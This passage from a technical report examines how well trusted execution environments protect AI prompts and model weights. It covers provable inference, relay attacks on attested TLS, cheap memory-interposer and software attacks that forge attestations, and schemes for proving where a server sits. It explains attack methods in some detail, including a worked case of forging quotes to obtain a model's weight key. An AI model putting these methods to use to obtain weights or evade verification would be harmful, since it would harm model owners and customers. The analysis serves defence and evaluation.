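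The customer must still trust the TEE's hardware, the assumptions behind the theorems and whoever decides which software to approve. With Bastion, they must also trust the program reading from the other end of the pipe, or find a proof for it too. The biggest limitation is scale, since both models are tiny compared with those leading AI companies sell. llama2.c is also a short program for ordinary processors, whereas commercial services run far larger software across many GPUs. Confine shows that it is possible to prove data retention claims about working inference software, but no large provider offers such a proof yet.

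### Proving which model gave the answer

Kang and colleagues also audited six AI services based on TEEs and found that a customer's checks could pass even when the service ran a model the customer had not approved. A zero-knowledge proof of the computation would prevent this without relying on the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the idea. The provider commits to a model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of its weights. It then sends each response with a proof that the committed model produced it, and the customer can check this proof without seeing the weights.

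Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than the inference they were about, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting. They are now merely expensive. Anthropic and several universities released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its costs. In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a second system and compared the two:

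| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 under heavy load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
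| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, a single token | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stopped |

The two cost figures have different baselines, so they are not evidence that Sable is cheaper. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, in batches of 24 requests, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. A customer would have to read the answer before receiving the proof.

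Sable currently suits only models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve avoids this, and its designers proved in Lean, another proof assistant, that the protocol hides the weights. But they don't promise that the running code matches the protocol they verified, and a mistake in the program that generates the proofs could expose the weights.

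FlashProve and Sable also require the provider to serve customers a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. A proof needs one exact answer, but ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and its results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups its work. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original 86.3% of the time. The practical loss may be smaller, because similar versions of two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

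A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its replies. If a proof costs 72 times as much as inference, proving one reply in a hundred would add about 72% to the computing bill. If the provider had to commit to every reply before it learned which ones to prove, it could not routinely swap models without getting caught. But it would need the original prompts to make the proofs, so it would have to store them for a while or ask customers to send them again. Neither kind of proof stops the provider from reading the prompt or keeping a copy, because the provider runs the model itself.

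## Does the customer's connection end at the attested machine?

A customer sends prompts over a network connection, and whoever controls the other end can read them. A valid attestation shows that some machine is running the approved software, but not that this machine is the one receiving the customer's data.

The difference is easy to overlook because a request may pass through several gateways before it reaches a confidential virtual machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that tested NVIDIA's firewall) describes what someone who controls that route could do. The attacker gets the customer's computer to accept a substitute server, reads the request there, and forwards it to the genuine service. The customer receives the correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

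Some services deal with this by encrypting the prompt a second time, inside the ordinary connection, so that only the TEE can read it. Others use attested TLS, which ties the attestation to the connection.

### Before, during or after the handshake

TLS is the protocol that protects most connections on the internet. In its current version, TLS 1.3, each connection starts with a handshake:

1. The customer's computer sends a random number and a public "key share".
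2. The server replies with its own key share. Each side combines the other's share with a private number, and both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't calculate.
3. The server sends a certificate that says who it is, then signs the conversation so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same conversation, and the customer's data can follow.

Attested TLS adds the TEE's attestation at one of three points:

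| Form | When the machine attests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-handshake, such as Intel's RA-TLS | Before the connection starts | The attestation may be old |
| Intra-handshake, such as a draft called TLS-a | During step 3 | The keys that will protect the data do not exist yet |
| Post-handshake | After step 4 | It takes another exchange of messages, and the customer's software must hold its data back until the check passes |

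In 2024 Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, recommended the intra-handshake form as both fast and secure, but Sardar's own later work is the main reason to doubt that.

### Diverting a connection to another machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed RA-TLS and TLS-a with ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, an attacker can read, block and change every message on the network but can't break the encryption. ProVerif searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated goal. Unlike AWS's proof about its Isolation Engine, this kind of analysis covers a protocol's design, not any product's code.

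Ordinary TLS and attestation have different goals. In ordinary TLS, the server has a certified long-term identity and proves it during the handshake. Attestation is meant to ensure that nobody can alter the evidence, that the evidence is fresh, and that it belongs to the key the server is using. RA-TLS and TLS-a sacrifice the TLS goals for the attestation goals. Both send the attestation in place of the usual certificate, and the server signs the handshake with a temporary key, so the customer learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

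An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine, anywhere, that runs the same software in a TEE. This would do little harm if every TEE were sound, but one compromised machine is enough to endanger every customer. Suppose an AI company runs its service in a guarded data centre, and an attacker owns a genuine server whose protected memory they can read. The attacker installs the same software on that server and redirects the company's traffic to it. Attestation succeeds because the measurements match and the signature is valid, so the attacker can read the customers' prompts.

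Public software with a reproducible build slightly helps an attacker, because anyone can make a copy with the right measurements. But keeping the software secret would be a weak defence, since the provider's own staff would still have it. The customer needs to check the server's identity as well as its software.

### Relaying a genuine attestation

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied a second attack, which remains possible even after a protocol's designers have fixed diversion. They asked whether an attestation belongs to the connection on which the customer receives it. Their goal was:

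if the customer accepts an attestation on a connection with secret x, and the machine produced it on a connection with secret y, then x = y

If x and y can differ, an attacker can stand between two connections and carry the attestation from one to the other. A TLS connection has several secrets, so the researchers defined three levels of binding:

| Level | Secret | When both sides can calculate it |
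|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret from the key shares | After step 2 |
| 2 | The key that encrypts the customer's part of the handshake | After step 2 |
| 3 | The key that encrypts the customer's data | After the server's final message in step 4 |

Level 3 protects the prompt. An attestation made in step 3 can't include a secret that depends on step 4, and the researchers found that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 2 at most. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, using nonces, the server's public key, a value derived from the start of the handshake, and combinations of these, but none prevented relay attacks.

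Whether an attacker needs to steal a key depends on what the attestation contains. If it contains only the customer's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and pass its answer back without stealing any key, but may still have to get past a certificate check if the customer makes one. Including the server's public key is better because the server must then sign the handshake with the matching private key. An attacker who has stolen that key can still sign a new handshake with the customer and attach a genuine attestation.

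CVE-2026-33697, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws, is a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, that an attacker can exploit with a stolen key. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. The attacker must first extract the temporary key from the server, through physical access or a side channel in the processor. Cocos AI redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained, and there was no patch when the entry appeared in March.

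An attacker who can extract keys from a TEE can often read the prompts there too, but a stolen key can be more useful than a single look at the memory, because it lets the attacker impersonate the service to new customers from another machine. Keys can also leak without an attack on the hardware. Some systems send the key to the machine from outside, so another party already has a copy. A software bug could expose the key, and bad random numbers could make it guessable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AMD's Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The attestation would still be valid, because AMD's firmware signs the public key without checking how the software generated it.

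The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in internet encryption software, had the same score. But Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read a vulnerable server's memory, while MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) classes the Cocos AI attack as local and highly complex. The MITRE record also includes a March assessment by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that listed no known exploitation. Sardar and colleagues also compare the score with the lower scores of several attacks on TEE hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison is doubtful because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score, and a hardware attack is one way to obtain the key that a relay attack requires.

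### Which products were affected?

In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the vulnerability affected WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs applications in confidential virtual machines. The report mentioned CVE-2026-33697 in the same sentence, but that entry lists only Cocos AI as an affected product. It adds that researchers had demonstrated the same class of flaw in several other systems. The advisories give a more exact picture:

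| System | Advisories from its maker | Researchers' assessment in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | One in March, with a CVE entry; two more in August, both scored 9.1 | Not among the systems they list as still vulnerable |
| Contrast | One on relay attacks, 29 July, scored 7.4 | Still vulnerable |
| Privasys, software for TEEs | Seven in September, scored 6.3 to 7.4 | Two components moved to post-handshake attestation |
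| Private Processing | None in the researchers' list | Still vulnerable, after a change of design |

The press was therefore right about Contrast, although Edgeless Systems published its advisory more than three weeks after the SC Media report. The company published a more severe advisory in August, but it concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, not relay attacks.

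The two August advisories for Cocos AI describe more serious mistakes. On AMD processors, for example, the verifier could accept an attestation whose report data was empty or missing, which means the attestation was not tied to any nonce or key. A developer could make that mistake with any form of attested TLS, and better timing would not prevent it.

### WhatsApp and the audit

The evidence about Private Processing is more limited. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but an AI model needs the unencrypted text to summarise a message. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built Private Processing to run such features in TEEs, where Meta itself should be unable to see the messages. This protection depends on the user's phone being connected to one of those TEEs, so a relay attack would defeat the system's main purpose.

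In July, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet listed Meta's system as tying its attestation only to the customer's nonce, the weaker of the two designs described above. By September, they had classed Meta's updated specification with those that combine a nonce and the server's public key. If both descriptions are accurate, Meta made the attack harder, because an attacker would now also need a private key. The case against Private Processing still rests on the researchers' model of its protocol. They have not published working attack code for any of these systems, and they say they took no real data.

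Sardar, in a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, said that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively and could not discover the relay attacks. This is plausible, since a reviewer can check that code follows a protocol without checking that the protocol is sound. But the remark comes from the people who found the attacks, and it doesn't show that Trail of Bits was asked to analyse the protocol formally or that it reviewed the same version. The remark is better evidence of a gap in what audits usually cover than of carelessness in this one.

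Sardar and colleagues go further and say closed-source systems are "most likely more vulnerable" than open ones, because fewer people can review them. They offer no comparison to support this. Their own method suggests that less openness may be enough, since ProVerif needs a precise description of the messages and keys but not the source code. A provider could publish that description without revealing its model, its servers or most of its software.

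### Did attestation fail?

SC Media described the problem as a possible fundamental flaw in remote attestation. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that particular protocols failed, while the hardware and its signed evidence worked as designed. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and so has an interest in reassuring customers, but the distinction is correct. The researchers did not break TDX or SEV-SNP, and in a relay attack the signature is genuine and the measurements are accurate.

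The press had a point about the consequences, however. A customer in another city can use an attestation only over a connection, and a genuine attestation offers no protection if the data goes to a different machine. But the press was wrong to extend this to every use of attestation. A relay would not defeat the key server in the earlier example, because only the attested virtual machine can decrypt the server's reply.

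Van Lare proposes a similar approach, in which the customer first attests the TEEs, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and then uses the secret to set up the connection. This suits a company that connects its own TEEs to one another, but it would be harder to use for a public service such as WhatsApp, whose users' phones are not TEEs. Van Lare also says that possessing the secret proves successful attestation, but this is true only until somebody steals it. The attacker could then impersonate the service, much as with a stolen TLS key.

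### Repairing the link

Post-handshake attestation solves the timing problem. After the handshake, both sides can derive a value called an exporter from the connection's secrets. The machine includes this value in its attestation, and the customer's computer compares it with its own.

Suppose an attacker holds one connection to the customer and another to the genuine machine. The first produces the value 4f1a and the second produces 92c7 (real values are much longer). The machine attests to 92c7, the customer expects 4f1a, and the check fails. A stolen TLS key doesn't help, because the attacker would also need the genuine machine to sign a value from a connection it isn't part of.

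Post-handshake attestation also lets a customer request a new attestation during a long connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that most uses need such repeated checks anyway, so a separate check during the handshake would add needless complexity. Sardar helped design the leading post-handshake proposal. Its formal analysis was still in progress at the time of Sardar's talk, so customers should not treat the proposal as proven.

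An exporter prevents relaying, but the customer still can't tell whose machine is attesting. To prevent diversion, the server should also present an ordinary certificate and prove that it holds the matching key. An attacker with a compromised TEE elsewhere would then have to steal the company's certificate key too. But a certificate usually identifies a company or a web address, so a dishonest provider could still divert customers to a compromised machine of its own. A customer could rule this out with a trustworthy list of the provider's chip IDs, which the provider may want to keep private.

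Gu, Chen and colleagues proposed another repair, TLSLatch, in September 2026. It attests that the server's key share for the current connection came from inside the TEE. An attacker who substitutes a different key share will fail to match the attestation, and one who passes on the genuine share can't calculate the connection's secret, because only the TEE and the customer can. Software on the customer's computer holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, and the server still has to present its usual certificate.

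TLSLatch's main attraction is that providers can add it without changing their applications, certificates or TLS software. It completed small requests in 57–66% less time than a system that runs one encrypted connection inside another. Gu, Chen and colleagues tested the server only on a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, so they haven't shown the same results on Intel or AMD hardware. TLSLatch can't protect a customer from an attacker who has both the service's certificate key and a compromised TEE that the customer's policy accepts.

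### The search for a standard

The IETF created a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. Its charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*) requires the group to tie attestation to both the connection and the server's ordinary identity, without changing TLS. The group must also involve researchers in formal analysis while it writes the specification. According to Sardar (2026), no earlier IETF group had formal analysis in its charter.

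The designers of TLS-a withdrew their draft in July 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable demonstration software. A successor draft combines attestation during the handshake with attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the handshake attestation still includes no shared secret and so doesn't prevent relaying.

By late October, SEAT had adopted only a use-case document, according to the IETF. It had not adopted the successor to TLS-a or the post-handshake proposal, though both had new versions from September. Customers who use attested TLS at the end of 2026 therefore still depend on each vendor's own design. They should ask whether the attestation covers a secret from the completed connection, and whether their software waits for that check before sending a prompt.

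## What if the provider tampers with the hardware?

Even if a customer's connection ends at the attested machine, someone who can open the case might tamper with the hardware. The provider owns the server, employs the technicians and controls who enters the building. Chip vendors design TEEs to withstand attacks from the provider's software, but they mostly assume that nobody will attack the hardware while it is running.

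### Trusting the keeper but not the operator

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. The separation is incomplete because the company that runs the chip also has physical possession of it. Asad and colleagues point out that under SEV-SNP's threat model, the hypervisor's operator is untrusted but whoever holds the hardware is trusted, even though both are usually the same company in a commercial cloud.

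Customers could easily miss the risk of physical tampering in the advertising. NVIDIA promises to safeguard data "even from the host infrastructure provider", and its *What Is Confidential Computing?* adds that administrators with full system privileges cannot access data or models. Both statements are reasonable about software privileges, but neither mentions that a technician could use a circuit board to tamper with the hardware.

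According to Rezabek and colleagues, memory encryption is meant to stop someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. But Intel and AMD exclude active tampering from their security guarantees, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory while the server runs.

### Three cheap attacks

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or change the traffic between them.

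KU Leuven said that its Battering RAM interposer cost less than 50 euros. The device makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for an earlier attack of this kind, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying weakness remained.

WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, only observes the traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged with it. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them its secret seed.

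A month later, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers had estimated the cost of this type of equipment at about $170,000. The TEE.fail team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
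| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Role of the device | Redirects memory traffic | Observes it | Observes it |
| Main result | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX | A key for forging SGX quotes | A key for forging SGX and TDX quotes; secret keys from a program in an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

The TDX result is the most damaging for attestation. The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the key that signs a server's quotes. With it, they could certify their own signing key and forge a quote about any software, on any computer, without a TEE. The server they took the PCK from had the status "UpToDate", so a key server that enforced Intel's strictest policy would have accepted the forgeries.

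The AMD result is more limited. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. The processor had a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the interposer bypassed it by reading the memory traffic directly. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* says that TEE.fail also took AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers do not claim this in their own summary. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where they are exposed to an interposer. On AMD, a separate secure processor signs the attestation reports.

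### Why the encryption did not help

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, meaning that the result depends only on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. Suppose it writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to that address. An observer might see 8c41, f20b and 8c41. They can't decrypt these, but they know the third value equals the first. If they also know which few values the program might write, they can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its data. This is enough to recover a signing key when the signing program looks up stored values in an order that depends on the key.

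Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers avoided the problem by mixing a value that changed with every write into the encryption. But they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while server processors must protect up to a terabyte. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on existing processors, so a real fix will require new hardware.

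Server encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this with an interposer that drops chosen writes. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. On TDX, they used the interposer to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations.

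DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. TEE.fail's DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop is a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), an attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but a cloud provider already has them.

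### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs without breaking any of NVIDIA's keys. A protected GPU produces its own report, but the customer relies on the processor's quote to show that the GPU belongs to a confidential virtual machine. With a forged quote, the researchers could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them run a programming notebook and the interface to a language model without TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's check.

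Suppose machine C, which has no protection, requests the key to a model's weights from the key server in the earlier example. Machine C's owner has a stolen PCK and uses it to forge a quote with the approved measurements, the correct nonce and machine C's public key. Machine C sends this quote along with a real report from a GPU elsewhere. Both pass the key server's checks, so the server encrypts the key to the weights for machine C, whose owner can now copy the weights.

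NVIDIA could make it harder for an attacker to use a report from another machine's GPU by tying the GPU's signature more closely to one processor. This probably wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could buy a genuine GPU and connect it to an unprotected machine. The GPU depends on the processor to isolate the driver that holds the session keys, and an unprotected machine wouldn't provide that isolation.

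According to *GPU TEE*, a set of personal notes on NVIDIA's design, one of the company's goals is to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. The DDR memory belongs to the processor, so NVIDIA can meet this goal only if Intel and AMD protect against such attacks, and both exclude them from their threat models.

### Do physical attacks belong in scope?

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its server encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It suggested an optional integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, as extra protection against redirected memory. A day later, Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new attack affected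 its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but it did not change its position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

AMD has patched an attack even though it places that attack outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, which also requires physical access. Cost may explain the exception, because AMD could fix this flaw in firmware.

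Asad and colleagues argue that the 2025 attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, calls the physical security at AWS, Azure and Google extremely robust. Flashbots helps run BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that the TEE.fail researchers attacked. It replied that the researchers had used a laboratory machine and that its threat model needed no change.

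Unmitigated Risk argues the opposite. Cloud providers have physical access to every server they operate, and confidential computing claims to protect customers from the provider.

The second argument is stronger for a customer who fears the provider. Asad and colleagues show that the vendors described their products' limits accurately, but they don't show that a product with those limits meets the customer's needs. Excluding physical attacks was also easier to justify when an attack seemed to cost $170,000. RAND's conditions for protecting model weights at SL4 include a TEE that resists physical attack, and statements from Intel and AMD indicate that TDX and SEV-SNP do not meet this condition by themselves. A developer aiming for SL4 would have to add other physical security.

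### Breaks that need only software

A provider, or an intruder on its host, may not need to touch the hardware at all. Rezabek and colleagues cite Heracles, a 2025 attack in which a malicious hypervisor extracted secrets from the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines. More followed in 2026:

| Attack | Target | What a malicious host could do |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine |
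| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory, and forge attestations |
| BreakFAST | AMD SEV-SNP | Forge attestations and switch on debug mode |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory, and forge attestations |
| SKYFALL | AMD SEV-SNP | Read leftover data from the processor's cache |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Work out users' prompts from patterns of memory access |

Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior all exploit the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries requests between the parts of an AMD processor. The untrusted host can influence how the network routes those requests. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the first of these attacks in April. XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes an attack on the table that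 records who owns each page of memory. When the secure processor tries to set up the table, its writes go to a device the attacker controls. The processor's checks still pass, but the real table is never initialised. The three attacks suggest that AMD has to fix a weakness in the design rather than three isolated mistakes.

StackWarp and SKYFALL exploit the processor's cores instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD rated StackWarp's severity at only 4.6 out of 10, although the attack lets a host take control of software inside the protected machine. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that builds on an older one and exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for it.

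TDXRay matters most to people who send prompts. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits it into words and pieces of words by looking them up in a table. The host can't read the table entries, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokeniser uses, and researchers reconstructed prompts from a single recording of these accesses. The attestation would remain fully accurate during such an attack. In *TDXRay*, AMD says that such techniques are already known and fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It recommends writing software whose behaviour does not depend on secret data, which for an AI developer would mean adapting the tokeniser.

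### When a true statement becomes false

An accurate attestation can become misleading if researchers later find a flaw in the firmware it reports. A valid attestation may then come from a vulnerable machine until the vendor fixes the flaw, the provider installs the fix and the customer's verifier starts rejecting the old version. Unmitigated Risk points out that vulnerable SGX machines kept their "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022.

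How a vendor reports a fix also affects how strongly a verifier can confirm that it is installed. AMD's patch for the physical attack mentioned above did not change the bootloader's version number on first-generation SEV-SNP chips, so the verifier has to check a separate bit in the report that shows whether the fix is present. This is weaker evidence than a new version number because an attacker who controlled the firmware could set the bit, whereas old firmware cannot sign for a newer version.

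A stolen key is harder to deal with than a flaw because an update can't undo the theft. The vendor can revoke the key's certificate, but only once it learns the key was stolen, and someone who copied a PCK from their own server would have no reason to tell Intel. Intel also does not treat WireTap or TEE.fail as vulnerabilities, so the attacks alone do not make any machine "out of date".

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, carried out the most lasting kind of theft, the extraction of the root seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors mentioned earlier. They needed only software. AMD derives a value for each firmware version from this seed by repeated hashing:

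s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware version 7 receives s₇ and can calculate s₆, but it can't reverse the hash to find s₈. An attacker with the root seed can calculate all of these values and sign a report for any version, including one AMD hasn't released.

Their attack began with a flaw in the secure processor's permanent startup code. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, and it let them load their own firmware. Updating the firmware doesn't help if somebody has already taken the seed, because the seed is fused into the chip and the forged report will show the updated version. AMD's keys for cloud companies don't solve this, since AMD delivers them through a channel that relies on the chip's own key. A customer who needs certainty would have to refuse first-generation chips, or trust the provider to have kept attackers off them.

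### Proving where a machine is

If cheap devices can defeat a TEE, customers have good reason to ask who has physical access to the machine because, as Flashbots observes, a server in somebody's basement can produce a valid attestation.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues designed, adds evidence from the cloud company. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores startup measurements and signs them. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers. In the stronger version of the design, a customer rents a whole physical server, and the process works like this:

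1. As the server starts, its TPM records measurements of the firmware and host operating system. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, the software version that serves the virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a statement that vouches for this key.
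3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote.
5. It checks both signatures, the cloud company's certificate and the hash. It also checks that the two quotes agree about the software, because some of their measurements cover the same components.

DCEA targets what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a genuine server in a data centre. Each piece of evidence is valid, but the pieces come from different machines, so the hash or the measurements should fail to match.

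Rezabek and colleagues proved that if the verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM evidence came from the same physical machine. The proof compares DCEA with a hypothetical TEE that can correctly report its location, and shows that an attacker who controls all the host's software can't make the two behave differently.

But the theorem assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, and TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen PCK could rent a genuine cloud server, copy the hash of its virtual TPM's key into a forged TDX quote, and present the two together. To catch this, the verifier would need something more, such as a list of the processors the cloud company owns.

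The team built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five clouds they surveyed that offered everything they needed. A complete check took about 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough for most uses because customers need it only occasionally. The design does not work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers the comparison requires.

The extra evidence also discloses more about the provider. A virtual TPM's certificate often reveals which cloud region the server is in, and which part of that region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest making the comparison inside the virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no, so that the verifier never sees the certificate.

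### A certificate for the chip

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, proposed in September 2026, is a simpler scheme in which an organisation signs a certificate for each chip ID. It uses no TPM, so it avoids the delay and the risk of flaws in the TPM.

| | DCEA | TEE Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine | The cloud company | Any organisation that manages it |
| Processors | Intel TDX | Intel and AMD, with Arm tested in emulation |
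| Time | About 0.6 seconds in total | Under 10 milliseconds on top of ordinary attestation |
| Checks the hypervisor | Yes, on a rented physical server | No |
| Forgery with a key from the attacker's own chip | Outside the proof's assumptions | Rejected, because Intel's certificate names the wrong chip |

TEE Anchor therefore handles TEE.fail better. An attacker who steals a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) also gets Intel's certificate for it, but that certificate contains the ID of the attacker's own chip, which the cloud company never endorsed. The organisation can also revoke a certificate as soon as it suspects a problem, without waiting for the chip vendor.

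DCEA protects better against the software attacks, since a customer can refuse a server that starts with an unapproved hypervisor, so the two designs could work together. Intel's own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, resembles TEE Anchor but covers only Intel processors. Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining Intel's scheme with DCEA for the same reason.

Despite its purpose, TEE Anchor shows only that an organisation claims a chip, not where the chip is. The claim remains valid even if somebody moves the server to an unguarded room. The organisation must also revoke the certificate when it sells a machine. Someone could also steal a chip's keys before the server arrives, so Sakurai suggests that organisations reset them at installation.

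The Proof of Cloud Alliance does more to check location. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations keep a shared register that matches chips to places, and a majority must approve each addition. Members may have to visit the site and see the machine. This takes more work than signing a certificate, but it doesn't rely on trusting a single company.

### Who does the remedy help?

A proof of location is most useful when the customer doesn't know who runs the machine. WireTap advises blockchain networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted member, and a proof of location lets a network admit strangers who rent from a reputable cloud. An AI customer may be in a similar position. A small inference company could claim to use Google's data centres while running the model on its own servers, and requiring a certificate from Google would show whether the claim was true.

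| What the customer fears | Does proof of location help? |
|---|---|
| An unknown operator with its own hardware | Yes |
| An outsider who forges quotes with a key from another server | Yes, if the verifier checks the chip ID |
| A technician inside the cloud company | Only if the company's own controls stop the technician |
| The cloud company itself, or a government that can compel it | No |

An AI developer that rents directly from a large cloud company gains much less. It already knows whose data centre it is using, and the company issuing the certificate is the one it might have wanted protection from. Rezabek and colleagues accept this and treat the data centre as a neutral third party, because the provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack.

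The argument depends on the chance of getting caught. A provider that cares only about money would refrain if

chance of discovery × loss > gain

Suppose a provider could gain $1 billion by stealing a model but would lose $50 billion in business if customers found out. The threat to its reputation would be enough to deter it if the chance of discovery were above 2%. A chance that high seems likely for a scheme involving many employees and servers, since an employee might talk. It is less certain for one interposer on one server, which leaves no trace in the attestation. The calculation also changes if a government orders the attack and forbids the company to disclose it. According to the Ars Technica article, it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own TEEs.

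Reputation is the weakest safeguard when the operator is the party being inspected. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes proposals to use confidential virtual machines to verify how AI systems are evaluated and deployed. If a government or an AI company ran those machines in its own data centre, it would have unlimited time to tamper with the hardware and a strong motive to falsify the results. A certificate showing that the machine was in that data centre would confirm only that the inspected party had physical access to it.

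## Do distrustful parties need open hardware?

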